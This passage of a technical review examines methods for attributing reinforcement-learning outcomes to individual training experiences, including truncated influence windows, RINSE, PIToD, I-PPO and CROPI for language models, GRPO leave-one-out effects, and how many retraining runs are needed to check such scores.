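At $L=2$, the truncated score is the replay score of 0.0056 plus about 0.0008 for the data shift in the first round and 0.0007 for the shift in the second. This recovers 63% of the full influence. Evaluating the policy after two rounds instead gives ten times the full influence, because the eight later rounds of training have not yet reduced the effect. That value is correct for the policy at that point but is a poor estimate of the effect on the final policy.

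Liu and colleagues' estimator, RL-IF, moves the evaluation to the end of the window. With its sampling term, the data can respond throughout the window. Without that term, the method combines an early evaluation with a depth of zero. Rege considers the one-buffer method of Hu and colleagues similar, and treats it as a practical stand-in for a truncated influence with a small $L$ and a nearby target checkpoint.

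### How deep is deep enough?

Rege bounds the error from stopping the response after $L$ rounds:

$$\big|I^{\text{rec}}_t-I^{(L)}_t\big|\ \le\ d\sum_{s=t+L+1}^{T} q_s\,v_s\prod_{u=t+1}^{s-1}g_u$$

Here $d$ is the initial sensitivity, a bound on how far the parameters move per unit of weight on the experience. The factor $g_u$ bounds how much the update in round $u$ can stretch a parameter displacement. The sensitivity $q_s$ bounds how much the probabilities of the next experience change per unit of displacement, and $v_s$ is the largest gap in the expected final target between two possible next experiences. The sum covers only the rounds that the truncation leaves out, so one can choose the smallest $L$ that brings the sum below a given tolerance.

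Suppose 50 rounds remain, $d=0.1$, and $q_s v_s=1$ in every round. If every $g_u$ equals $g$, the bound is $0.1\,(g^L+g^{L+1}+\dots+g^{49})$. For $g=0.9$, it equals $0.9^L-0.9^{50}$. The table gives the bound for three growth factors.

| $L$ | $g=0.9$ | $g=1$ | $g=1.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 5.0 | 20.9 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 4.5 | 20.4 |
| 21 | 0.104 | 2.9 | 17.4 |
| 22 | 0.093 | 2.8 | 17.1 |
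| 49 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If perturbations shrink by a factor of 0.9 per round, $L=22$ is the smallest depth that keeps the error under 0.1. If they grow by a factor of 1.05 per round, leaving out even the last round allows an error of 1.1, so only the full horizon meets the tolerance. Whether an error of 0.1 is small depends on the size of the influence. If an experience has a truncated score of +0.05, an error of 0.1 means its true influence could be positive or negative.

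The favourable case is hard to establish for neural networks because the factor $g$ has to cover every direction in which the parameters could move. Large networks usually have many directions in which the loss is nearly flat and a gradient step leaves a displacement almost unchanged, so a guaranteed factor below 1 is unlikely. At $g=1$, the example needs a depth of 49 out of 50 rounds. The effect of a particular experience may well fade much faster than the worst case, but tightening the bound to reflect this would require more information about the direction of its displacement.

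### The case against long windows

In practice, estimates get worse as the window grows, because each round adds approximation error to the error carried over from earlier rounds. The door example, which makes longer windows look better, omits this error by assuming that every effect is known exactly. The estimates worsened slowly in the fixed-rollout tests of Liu and colleagues, but those tests leave out errors in the sampling term.

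Long windows can also cause off-policy mismatch. The original run's policy at round $k+8$ collected that round's logged buffer. If we remove harmful records from round $k$ and retrain, the new policy may have drifted from the original one by round $k+8$, so it would train on states it rarely visits and on advantages estimated for another policy. Liu and colleagues limit the drift with a KL penalty during retraining, but warn that very long windows still cause a severe mismatch. The mismatch also affects explanations, since a replay score over eight rounds describes how the altered learner would respond to data it might never have collected.

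Storage also grows with the number of gradient steps in the window. In their language-model experiment, Liu and colleagues take 32 steps per round on a model with 2.7 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, saving the full model after each step would take about 170 gigabytes per round, or 52 terabytes for the run of 300 rounds. They avoid most of this storage by training only a small set of added weights, and they use a window of two rounds. One could also save fewer checkpoints and recompute the steps between them, which would take less storage but more computing time.

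Even a perfect score becomes harder to interpret over a long window, because the effect increasingly depends on other experiences. The door record has an effect of +0.0091 after ten rounds, but if the agent never learned to use the levers, its effect would stay at −0.0010. The difference of 0.0101 comes from the record and the lever practice together. Leave-one-out effects count it twice, once when we remove the record and again when we remove the practice. A real run has far more such combinations. On Ant, Liu and colleagues collect 4,096 records per round for 500 rounds, or about two million records. Saying that one of them caused the final gait would usually be misleading.

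A long window can also hide causes that mattered at the time. A record that caused a real drop in return can, like the lucky move on the ice, have a full-run score near zero, so that score doesn't help explain the drop.

### A window that ends when return falls

Liu and colleagues compromise with windows of at most five rounds. Their filtering method, RINSE, trains normally and checks the mean episode return of each new buffer. It closes the window early if the return is lower than the previous buffer's. It then scores every record in the window by its effect on the policy at the end of the window, and filters and retrains before starting the next one.

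For example, suppose the mean returns of successive buffers are 100, 120, 135 and 130. The search ends at the fourth buffer, and the window covers the first three. Training on the third buffer produced the policy with a mean return of 130. The window therefore includes the update that lowered the return, and the algorithm as written uses the resulting weaker policy as the reference for the scores. This fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' requirement that the reference policy be strong. However, including the update may help the method find the records responsible for the drop.

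The rule is also sensitive to noise. If the policy has stopped improving and the measured returns vary independently around a constant, the window has a 1/2 chance of reaching two rounds, a 1/6 chance of reaching three, and a 1/120 chance of reaching five. The average length is then only 1.7 rounds, so the adaptive window is close to a local one.

A five-round window also follows a record from the first buffer through all five rounds, but a record from the last buffer through only one. Ranking them together mixes long-term and short-term effects. That may be acceptable for choosing which records to delete, but it makes the scores awkward to compare as explanations.

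Liu and colleagues found that the adaptive rule matched or beat a fixed window on all four control tasks they tested. The gap was largest on the walking robots Ant and BipedalWalker, where training with a fixed window was slow and erratic. On LunarLander, the adaptive rule gave a higher return with less variation. They conclude that the adaptive window is necessary, but these results support only the weaker claim that it is a good default.

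Another ablation compared windows of 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10 rounds on Ant and HalfCheetah. Longer windows sped up early learning, but the benefit levelled off at about four or five rounds, and the longest windows sometimes did slightly worse. This is the best available evidence for a moderate window in PPO, but it comes from the returns of filtered training runs, so it doesn't show why the benefit levels off. The effects of individual records may fade after five rounds, or they may continue while the estimates and logged data become too unreliable for us to detect them. Someone who wants to understand the full run could use a moderate window in the first case, but would miss later effects in the second.

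### Influence over a whole run

The direct way to measure full-run influence is to remove data and retrain. On Ant, collection and training take about 19 seconds per round in Liu and colleagues' timings, so 500 rounds take 2.7 hours. Removing each of the 500 buffers in turn, with 32 reruns per buffer to average out chance, would take about 2.4 years of computing on the same machine, even if each rerun started from a checkpoint at the point of removal. These reruns would score only whole buffers, not single records.

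*Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces policy iteration with turn-over dropout (PIToD), which avoids retraining by building the comparison into the network. PIToD is for off-policy agents, which store old experience in a replay buffer. These agents train both a policy and a Q-network, which predicts the return from taking an action in a state.

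Each experience $e_i$ gets a random binary mask $m_i$ that switches off parts of both networks. Whenever the agent trains on $e_i$, it uses only the parts that $m_i$ leaves on, so the gradient from $e_i$ changes only those parts. The flipped mask $w_i=1-m_i$ selects the other parts, which have never trained directly on $e_i$. Comparing the agent's performance under $w_i$ with that of the full network gives an estimate of the influence of $e_i$. Hiraoka and colleagues subtract the full network's performance from the flipped one's, so when performance is measured by return, a positive value marks a harmful experience, which is the reverse of the sign convention used here.

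In practice, the influence of a single experience was negligible, so PIToD gives one mask to each group of 5,000 consecutive experiences. Masking individual parameters hurt learning, so each network is built from 20 small networks, and the masks switch whole small networks on or off. For a simulated humanoid robot, PIToD took about 39 hours, while leave-one-out retraining for the same groups would have taken more than 460 days by the paper's estimate.

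The separation between the two halves is imperfect. Each mask turns on half of the parts, so two masks agree on average in half their positions, and removing one group also removes some of the influence of others. Information can also leak between the halves, because the parts that trained on a group help compute the training targets for other experiences, and those experiences train the remaining parts. Hiraoka and colleagues' proof that the flipped network is free of $e_i$'s gradients assumes that $e_i$ dominates the parts its mask leaves on, which can't hold when hundreds of groups share 20 small networks.

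The accuracy test was also limited. For four simulated robots, it measured how often the parts that had trained on an experience did better on that experience than the parts that had not. They did better on more than 90% of experiences for the Q-network, and on more than 70% to more than 90% for the policy, depending on the robot. This shows that the masks keep track of which parts learned from which data, but not that the scores match the effect of retraining without a group of experiences.

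In a more practical test, they searched for the group whose removal most improved the return. In the two worst of ten runs on Hopper, a one-legged robot, switching to the corresponding flipped network raised the return from about 1,000 to over 3,000. But the search picks the half-network with the highest measured return from up to 125 candidates, and some might do better for reasons unrelated to the group they exclude. Measuring the returns also took up to three million extra environment steps.

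PIToD does not transfer directly to PPO, mainly because PPO needs data from the policy it is updating. PIToD acts with the full network but trains a masked one. Off-policy learning works despite this difference. In PPO, the masked network would give the recorded actions different probabilities from the network that collected them, so before the first update the probability ratios would already differ from 1, and some would be outside the clipping range. Acting with the masked network would remove this mismatch, but each group of experience would then come from a different half of the network.

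An experience in a replay buffer also keeps training the same parts throughout the run, which maintains the difference between the two halves. In PPO, it would train them for only one round. Hundreds of later rounds would then train those parts on other data, which might erase the difference long before the run ends.

Even if these problems were solved, the method would leave out the sampling effect. The flipped network never trained directly on the group, but it did train on everything the agent collected afterwards, which the group helped determine. Rege therefore classifies influence in a fixed replay buffer under replay. The masks also change how the agent learns, as Hiraoka and colleagues acknowledge, so the scores describe the masked agent and may not apply to an ordinary one. The masks cannot be added after training, so the method cannot be used on a PPO run that has already finished.

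## Scoring rollouts when training language models

Experiences are harder to score when the policy is a language model. The reward usually arrives only at the last token, so individual tokens can't be told apart by their rewards. Storing gradients also takes a lot of space. At two bytes per parameter, one gradient of a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up 3 gigabytes, so storing one for each of 19,000 prompts would take 57 terabytes. Researchers also have to decide whether to count a prompt, a response or a token as one experience.

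### Prompt, response or token

A token corresponds most closely to a record in a robot's buffer. With a gradient-based score, the score of a response is the sum of its tokens' scores. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient of the target, then at the start of a round

$$\text{Score}(y) = \sum_t \hat A_t\,\big\langle g_{\text{ref}},\ \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\big\rangle$$

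Token scores can in principle reveal a bad step inside a good answer, but basic GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. If a solution makes an error in its second line, corrects it in the fifth and ends with the right answer, the error and the correction both get a positive advantage. Their scores can still differ because their gradients differ, but that difference doesn't show which of them led to the reward. As with any record, removing a token leaves the rest of the response unchanged.

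Scoring whole responses suits a reward that judges the whole text. It can help explain, for example, why a model has started to skip steps. Prompt scores are more useful for choosing training questions, because an engineer can select prompts in advance but not the responses to them.

### A target for whole responses

When Hu and colleagues applied their local method to a language model, they changed the unit from a single action to a prompt with its response. They also changed the target. Their training setup has two sources of reward. A reward model scores the finished text, and a penalty at every token discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model. The new target emphasizes the score for the finished text:

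$$f^{\text{seq}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi^{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\hat A^{\text{ref}}_{-1}(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, and $\hat A^{\text{ref}}_{-1}$ is the advantage estimate at the last token. $f^{\text{seq}}$ weights every token by the last token's advantage, whereas the earlier target, $f^{\text{return}}$, weights each token by its own.

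In theory this is an odd weight, because the advantage at the last token is the final reward minus the value network's prediction just before that token, when the network has seen almost the whole response. Suppose responses to a prompt earn 0.5 on average and one earns 0.9. An accurate value network might predict 0.88 before the last token, which leaves an advantage of only 0.02 for a response that is 0.4 better than average. The target therefore works best when the value network is not very good at predicting the reward from a nearly finished response.

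In an experiment on reducing toxic output, with responses of 30 tokens and three random seeds, filtering with $f^{\text{return}}$ improved the model faster than PPO at first but levelled off at about the same reward. Filtering with $f^{\text{seq}}$ reached a clearly higher reward. The experiment doesn't show how much of this difference came from emphasizing the final score and how much came from giving all tokens the same weight.

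### Removing one response from a GRPO group

Hu and colleagues leave GRPO to future work but expect their framework to extend to it if the unit of attribution and each sample's gradient are well defined. The difficulty is that a response's advantage in GRPO depends on the other responses to the same prompt.

Suppose a model answers a question four times and only one answer is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Removing an answer and recomputing the advantages gives the following values.

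| Responses in the group | Advantage of the success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| One failure removed | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| The success removed | – | 0 |

Without the success, the three failures teach the policy nothing. Their gradients depended on a response that is no longer there.

To make a leave-one-out claim, one must therefore specify whether removing a response changes the other responses' advantages and whether the update is still divided by the original group size. These choices can even change the sign of the estimated contribution. Suppose the model's only parameter is the log-odds of answering correctly, and it currently answers correctly with probability 0.25. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.75 for a correct response and −0.25 for a wrong one. Averaging advantage times gradient over the four responses gives an update of 0.433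 towards correct answers. The table shows how much each removal would reduce this update.

| Response removed | Advantages kept, divide by 4 | Advantages recomputed, divide by 4 | Advantages recomputed, divide by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The success | +0.325 | +0.433 | +0.433 |
| One failure | +0.036 | +0.079 | −0.038 |

The same failure helps in two columns and hurts in the last. It gives the policy an example to avoid, but including it in the average leaves less weight for more informative responses. Only the effects in the first column add up to the full update. With recomputed advantages and division by 4, the four effects add up to 0.671, because the contrast between the success and the failures counts toward the effect of each.

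The first column shows the effect of deleting a response after the advantages are computed, while recomputing the advantages shows what would happen if the model had never produced the response. Attribution scores that hold advantages constant estimate only the first effect.

*Learning from the Right Rollouts*, by Shu, Zhang and Hullman, uses PPO instead of GRPO because PPO's advantages rely on a value network rather than on the other responses in a group. The responses still aren't fully independent, because many PPO implementations rescale advantages using the mean and spread of the batch. Removing one response usually changes these statistics only slightly in a batch of hundreds, but can change them a lot in a GRPO group of four.

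Another way to avoid the problem is to score the whole group, because removing all the responses to a prompt leaves the advantages in other groups unchanged. *Behavior Injection* (2025) does this by estimating how one training step on a query and its group of outputs affects performance on other data. The estimate combines advantages with approximate dot products between gradients. The aim was to explain why some models gain more from reinforcement learning than others. On a synthetic mathematics task, the model with the fastest-growing reward also had higher estimated influence per step than models prepared in other ways. This compares models and doesn't test the score of any particular group.

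### Comparing responses with human solutions

Shu, Zhang and Hullman call their method influence-guided PPO (I-PPO). In each round, the model answers 64 questions eight times each, which fills a buffer with 512 responses. I-PPO then scores the responses against a validation set of questions $x^*$ with solutions $y^*$ that people prefer. It computes the gradient of the ordinary supervised loss on these solutions,

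$$\bar g_{\text{val}} = \nabla_\theta\, \frac{1}{|D_{\text{val}}|}\sum_{(x^*,y^*)} -\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x^*)$$

and takes its dot product with the gradient $g_i$ of each response's PPO loss. A positive score means that a small training step on the response would also make the human solutions more likely. I-PPO discards responses with negative scores and weights each remaining response by its score divided by the mean of the remaining scores. If three responses score 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, it drops the last one and gives the others weights of 1.5 and 0.5.

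This weighting strongly favours large gradients. If two responses have gradients in the same direction but one gradient is twice as long, the response with the longer gradient gets twice the score and therefore twice the weight, so it contributes four times as much to the summed gradient. Scoring takes about 0.12 seconds per response, or about a minute for a full buffer.

Shu and colleagues tested I-PPO on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: Rho-1B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3-4B and LLaMA-3-8B. The datasets were GSM8K, CollegeMath and MATH for mathematics, OlympiadBench for physics, and ECQA for questions about everyday behaviour. The table gives selected results in percent, with standard errors.

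| Model and dataset | Correct responses, PPO | Correct responses, I-PPO | Questions solved at least once, PPO | Questions solved at least once, I-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-1B, GSM8K | 40.3 ± 0.9 | 46.1 ± 0.7 | 72.7 ± 0.4 | 74.8 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 59.1 ± 1.0 | 69.9 ± 1.0 | 85.5 ± 0.3 | 86.0 ± 0.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, OlympiadBench | 16.1 ± 0.4 | 21.6 ± 0.6 | 40.2 ± 1.0 | 43.1 ± 0.2 |
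| Phi-3-4B, ECQA | 71.0 ± 1.3 | 76.8 ± 1.3 | 86.2 ± 0.5 | 86.2 ± 0.2 |

In these examples, I-PPO mainly made the models more consistent on questions they could already solve some of the time. Shu and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement in 36 of the 45 combinations of model, dataset and measure.

The standard errors come from "five independent runs of the trained model", which suggests that Shu and colleagues evaluated each trained model five times rather than training it five times. They also attribute some of the variation to floating-point calculations, which fits repeated evaluation better. If so, the standard errors omit the variation between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning, and the significance tests overstate the certainty of the results.

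I-PPO also has information that PPO lacks, because it uses full written validation solutions in every round, while PPO's reward depends only on the final answer. Shu and colleagues found that I-PPO did better than a filter that drops half the responses at random, so training on less data doesn't explain the gain. But a PPO run that also trained directly on the validation solutions would be a fairer comparison. Without one, it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from attribution and how much from the solutions.

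### Likeness to the solutions or gain in reward?

The reference gradient in I-PPO contains no reward, so reward affects a response's score only through the response's advantage. A high score therefore does not necessarily mean a gain in reward.

A small example shows how the two can differ. A question has two correct methods, A and B, and one common wrong answer. The policy is a softmax over three parameters, one for each choice, and it chooses each with probability 1/3. All the human solutions use method A. The value network correctly predicts a reward of 2/3.

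| Response | Advantage | I-PPO score | Rate of change in expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | +0.33 | +0.22 | +0.04 |
| Method B | +0.33 | −0.11 | +0.04 |
| Wrong answer | −0.67 | +0.22 | +0.15 |

Training on any of the three responses raises the expected reward. But I-PPO discards the response that uses method B, because making B more likely takes probability away from A. The wrong answer gets a positive score, since training on it makes that answer less likely and both methods more likely. In a real language model, two correct solutions share much of their wording, so the conflict would often be weaker than in this example.

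Shu and colleagues regard the comparison with human solutions as an advantage, because a reward based on the final answer can't detect faulty reasoning. They used GPT-4o to classify the reasoning in mathematics responses that reached the correct answer. Its labels matched human judgment on 93 of 100 responses. For Rho-1B, it labeled the reasoning flawed in 41% of the responses with negative scores and 22% of those with positive scores. For LLaMA-3-8B, the figures were 29% and 12%.

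So the scores are related to the quality of the reasoning, but they are a poor test of any one response. For all five models, GPT-4o found no flaw in most of the correct answers that I-PPO would discard. Most of the flaws it did find were shortcuts, where the response leaves out steps but reaches the right answer. In one example, a shop has two cats for every three dogs and 14 cats in total. The response states the ratio and concludes that there are 21 dogs. The answer and the reasoning are correct, but the response doesn't show the multiplication. A score that rewards similarity to fully written solutions would tend to penalize such a response even if the model had done the missing step correctly.

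Another possible explanation is that models take shortcuts most often on questions they already usually answer correctly. The value network predicts a correct answer on these questions, so the advantages are small and the sign of the score can depend on noise. Comparing responses to the same question that have similar advantages would help separate this from an effect of reasoning quality.

An analysis of text features also fits the likeness explanation. For Qwen2.5-3B, the features most common in responses with positive scores included step-by-step arithmetic and a final answer on its own line, marked with four hash signs. The prompt asks for this format, so learning it may well raise the reward too. This leaves the question open, but the analysis shows that a high score can partly reflect presentation.

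Shu and colleagues warn that the scores depend on the quality of the validation set, and that noisy or poor solutions make them less accurate. Performance fell somewhat when they used a smaller validation set, though it was largely stable with three quarters of the data. They tested the effect of having fewer solutions, but not whether the solutions cover different valid methods.

I-PPO also uses the scores to end training. More responses received negative scores as training continued, and I-PPO stops when none with a positive score remain. Shu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model has learned what it can. It could also mean that the model's responses no longer lead towards the human solutions, even though further training could still raise the reward.

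### Scoring prompts with old responses

*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, by Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, scores prompts and uses reward in the reference gradient. Its method is called CROPI, short for curriculum reinforcement learning with off-policy influence guidance. If $J(\theta; x)$ is the expected reward on prompt $x$, the influence of a training prompt $x$ on a validation prompt $x'$ is

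$$\text{Inf}(x, x') = \big\langle \nabla_\theta J(\theta;x),\ \nabla_\theta J(\theta;x')\big\rangle$$

This is the TracIn dot product, taken between two policy gradients. It requires answers that a program can check, but no written solutions.

Estimating these gradients for the current policy would normally require several new responses to every prompt. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a batch of 128, Zhu and colleagues measured 320 seconds to generate responses and 36 seconds for a forward and backward pass. CROPI avoids generating new responses by reusing $K$ responses per prompt that the base model $\beta$ produced before training:

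$$\hat g_\beta(\theta,x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|y_k|}\sum_t \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{k,t}\mid x,y_{k,<t})}{\beta(y_{k,t}\mid x,y_{k,<t})}\,\hat A^\beta_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{k,t}\mid x,y_{k,<t})$$

The ratio gives more weight to tokens that the current policy chooses more often than the base model did. CROPI corrects each token separately instead of multiplying the ratios over the whole response, to avoid the very large products that also affect Rege's reweighting. It therefore does not account for the different text that the current policy would have written before each token. This approximation is reasonable if training keeps the policy close to the base model, which Zhu and colleagues encourage with a KL penalty.

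The advantages $\hat A^\beta_k$ also remain those of the base model. If the base model solved a question twice in eight attempts, CROPI still computes a gradient for it after the policy has learned to solve it every time. The gradient stays at zero for a question the base model never solved, even if the policy now solves it occasionally and could learn a lot from it. Prompts that the base model always or never solves have no gradient, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, and excluding them left CROPI with about 19,000 of the 47,000 training prompts to score in the main experiment.

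### Compressing the gradients

CROPI stores the gradients using random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter vector. In theory, this approximately preserves the dot products between gradients, but it failed when Zhu and colleagues applied it directly. For each of 50 gradients, they identified the most similar tenth before projection and checked how many were still in the top tenth afterwards. Only about 13% were, which is close to chance.

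Projecting only a random 10% of the gradient's entries raised the figure to nearly 80%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that 16-bit arithmetic introduces numerical errors, which the full projection amplifies, but they did not establish the cause. Their training runs kept only 1% of the entries.

CROPI then scales every compressed gradient to the same norm, which turns the dot product into a cosine similarity. This prevents differences in response length and success rate from dominating the ranking. However, the score no longer estimates how much a prompt would improve the model, because a prompt with a tiny gradient can rank first if that gradient points in the right direction.

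When there are several validation sets, CROPI scores a prompt by adding the reciprocals of its ranks on each set. A prompt that ranks 1st on one set and 100th on another gets $1 + 0.01 = 1.01$. A prompt that ranks 2nd on both gets $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, so the prompt that ranks 1st on only one set scores slightly higher.

### How accurate are the prompt scores?

Zhu and colleagues also compared gradients from old responses with gradients from new ones after 200 training steps. The cosine similarity was above 0.6 for 40 of 50 prompts. But when they used each set of gradients to rank the prompts by similarity to one another, the top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by only 28.8%, though this is better than chance.

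Some of the disagreement may come from the new gradients, which are estimated from a limited number of responses. The test left out prompts that the base model or the later policy always or never solved. The old responses can be most misleading on these prompts, so the results may be better than they would be on the full training set.

Despite these errors, the selected prompts were useful. CROPI trains in phases, usually of 200 steps. At the start of each phase, it rescores the prompts, then trains with GRPO on the top 10%. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy in percent on GSM8K and MATH, the two benchmarks that supplied CROPI's validation prompts.

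| Training data | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 68.0 | 69.4 |
| Random 10% in each phase | 67.3 | 68.0 |
| Top 10% by influence, selected once | 68.6 | 68.7 |
| Top 10% by influence, selected in each phase | 69.5 | 70.3 |

The differences are about one or two percentage points, and the paper's table gives no standard errors. The gain in speed is larger. Zhu and colleagues report that training on all prompts took 2.66 times as many steps as CROPI. CROPI was still about 2.2 times as fast when the time spent on selection was included.

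The validation prompts came from the benchmarks' test sets, with up to 100 from each. Zhu and colleagues excluded them from the reported accuracies, but the selection still used information about the target benchmarks that ordinary training lacked. Benchmarks that supplied no validation prompts provide a cleaner test. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on them at the end of the reported runs was 29.6% with CROPI and 27.1% with all prompts. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 59.7% with CROPI and 56.7% with all prompts. For a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, there was almost no difference.

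A rough ranking may be enough because CROPI can pick a useful kind of question without ordering individual questions accurately. With GSM8K as the validation set, 71 of the 100 highest-ranked prompts came from GSM8K's training set at the start, and 99 did after 800 steps. Selecting prompts by text similarity might achieve part of the same gain, but the reported baselines don't include such a method. The results support using the scores to select thousands of prompts, but not claims that a particular prompt caused an improvement.

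### Influence on the final training reward

*Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents RFT-Inf, an estimator that measures a training example's importance by how its removal affects the final training reward. A first-order approximation makes this practical for large models.

This target is closer than similarity to human solutions or the direction of one update to what most people mean by a helpful example. It also covers a longer window than the scores in I-PPO and CROPI, which describe the policy at one point in training. But the comparison must use the same prompts with and without the example. Suppose a model always fails on one of ten training prompts and earns an average reward of 0.8 on each of the others. Its average training reward is 0.72. Removing the failed prompt from the average raises it to 0.80 even if the policy doesn't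 change, so the prompt would look harmful only because it is hard.

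## Checking whether the scores are right

An influence score predicts what would have happened without an experience, so the direct way to check it is to remove the experience and retrain. Removing one experience usually changes the result far less than changing the random seed does, so the test needs many runs. It also needs controls, because a score can look accurate for reasons unrelated to influence.

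### How many reruns a test needs

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the final return between runs with different seeds, and $d$ the true difference that removing an experience makes. With $n$ runs in each arm (one arm with the experience, one without), the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. To detect the effect in 80% of tests at the 5% significance level, $d$ must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

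$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

| Size of the effect | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| $s$ | 16 |
| $0.5\,s$ | 64 |
| $0.1\,s$ | 1,600 |
| $0.01\,s$ | 160,000 |

On the walking robot Ant, one full run takes about 2.7 hours, so the 3,200 runs needed to detect an effect of $0.1\,s$ would take nearly a year on one machine. Most single records probably have much smaller effects.

Tests therefore remove groups of records. If 1,000 records each add $0.001\,s$ to the return, testing one of them takes 16 million runs per arm, but testing all of them together takes 16. Grouping reduces the number of runs less when the groups are drawn at random, because helpful and harmful records partly cancel. If each of the 1,000 effects is $+0.001\,s$ or $-0.001\,s$ with equal probability, the group's total effect is typically about $0.03\,s$, and detecting it takes about 16,000 runs per arm. Removing the highest-scoring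 records and comparing the result with removing a random group of the same size is usually a clearer test.

But a group test is weak evidence about single scores. A method that spreads the credit for a good rollout evenly over its 200 records can perfectly predict the effect of removing whole rollouts and still be wrong about almost every record. Liu and colleagues' direct leave-one-out test on FrozenLake avoids this problem. With 256 runs in each arm, the smallest reliably detectable effect is $0.25\,s$ according to the formula. A correlation across many records can still be informative when most individual effects are too small to detect.

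It also helps to pair the runs, giving each run without the experience the same seed as a run with it. Some of the chance variation then affects both runs and cancels. If the returns of paired runs have correlation $r$, the test needs $16(1-r)s^2/d^2$ pairs. At $r = 0.9$, detecting an effect of $0.1\,s$ takes 160 pairs instead of 1,600. The benefit tends to shrink during the run, because once the two policies choose different actions, they reach different states and the same random numbers no longer produce matching events.

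### Getting more from each rerun

Noise also limits how well a good method can do on the linear datamodeling score and similar tests. With $R$ reruns per subset and a ratio $\lambda$ of noise variance to signal variance, even perfect scores reach a Pearson correlation of only $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. If $\lambda/R = 3$, this ceiling is 0.5, so a measured correlation of 0.4 would be close to the best possible.

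Vary and colleagues correct for the noise instead of averaging it away. They rerun each subset at least twice, use the disagreement between reruns to estimate the noise variance, and subtract it:

$$\text{signal variance} = \text{variance of the subset averages} - \frac{\text{noise variance}}{R}$$

For example, suppose each subset is rerun twice, the subset averages have a variance of 10, and the noise in a single run has a variance of 12. Averaging two runs halves the noise variance to 6, so the signal variance is $10 - 6 = 4$, and a measured correlation of 0.19 becomes $0.19 \times \sqrt{10/4} \approx 0.30$. If the estimated signal variance is zero or negative, the test has found no sign that the choice of subset matters, and it cannot show whether the scores are right.

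With this correction, it is better to spread a fixed number of reruns over many subsets than to rerun a few subsets many times. For correlations near zero, the standard error of the corrected value is roughly $\sqrt{(R+\lambda)/N}$, where $R$ is the number of reruns per subset and $N$ is the total number of reruns. With 3,200 reruns and the image classifier's $\lambda$ of 3.43, the standard error is about 0.11 for 100 subsets with 32 reruns each, and about 0.04 for 1,600 subsets with two reruns each. On three supervised tasks, the correction needed two to five times fewer reruns than plain averaging to reproduce a standard five-rerun score. Vary and colleagues did not test it on reinforcement learning, where $\lambda$ may be larger, but two reruns per subset are enough to estimate $\lambda$ there too.

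### Checks on fixed data

Almost all the randomness disappears if the rerun keeps the starting parameters, the logged buffers and the order of the minibatches. A single rerun then gives the replay effect of removing a record, apart from small floating-point differences. Deng and colleagues checked scores this way in supervised training and found these differences small compared with the other errors.

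For a one-round window, removing a record and repeating the optimization is a complete test, because replay and re-collection agree there. The optimization part of a PPO round took Hu and colleagues 2 to 5 seconds on control tasks. At that speed, a researcher could remove 1,000 records one at a time in roughly half an hour to an hour and a half, then compare the measured changes in the target function directly with the local scores. This checks the scores against the chosen target, but checking whether that target tracks the expected return requires new rollouts.

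*MAGIC* (2025) uses the term single-model attribution for attribution that concerns one fixed training run. Attribution usually concerns how a newly trained model would behave on average, which means it cannot trace behaviour that comes from chance in training back to the data. Explaining why a finished agent brakes too late requires attribution for that one run, while deciding whether to filter similar records in future requires the average.

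Over several rounds of training, reruns on fixed data no longer measure the re-collection effect, which is the shift an experience causes in the data collected later. Rege distinguishes this shift from ordinary training randomness. Because the shift is part of the experience's influence, a test of re-collection has to let each rerun collect its own data, even though this brings the noise back.

### Effects beyond the average

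Averaging over reruns can itself hide an effect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat training as drawing a model from a probability distribution that depends on the data. If $X$ is the measured behaviour after training on all the data and $Y$ the behaviour after training without one example, they define several kinds of influence:

$$\text{mean influence} = \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Y], \qquad \text{variance influence} = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Var}(X)$$

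A third kind, Wasserstein influence, measures how far one would have to move the outcomes in one distribution to turn it into the other.

A rollout can make training more reliable without changing the average return, and every test based on average return would miss this effect. For example, an agent might always reach a return of 100 when it trains on a certain rollout, but without it reach 150 in half the runs and 50 in the other half. The rollout's mean influence is zero, but its variance influence is 2,500 and its Wasserstein influence is 50. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression problem, where removing one point barely moved the average prediction but made the predictions much more uncertain. On handwritten digits, they predicted that removing certain examples would change the variance between runs with little change in the mean, and retraining confirmed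 this. All their experiments used fixed datasets.

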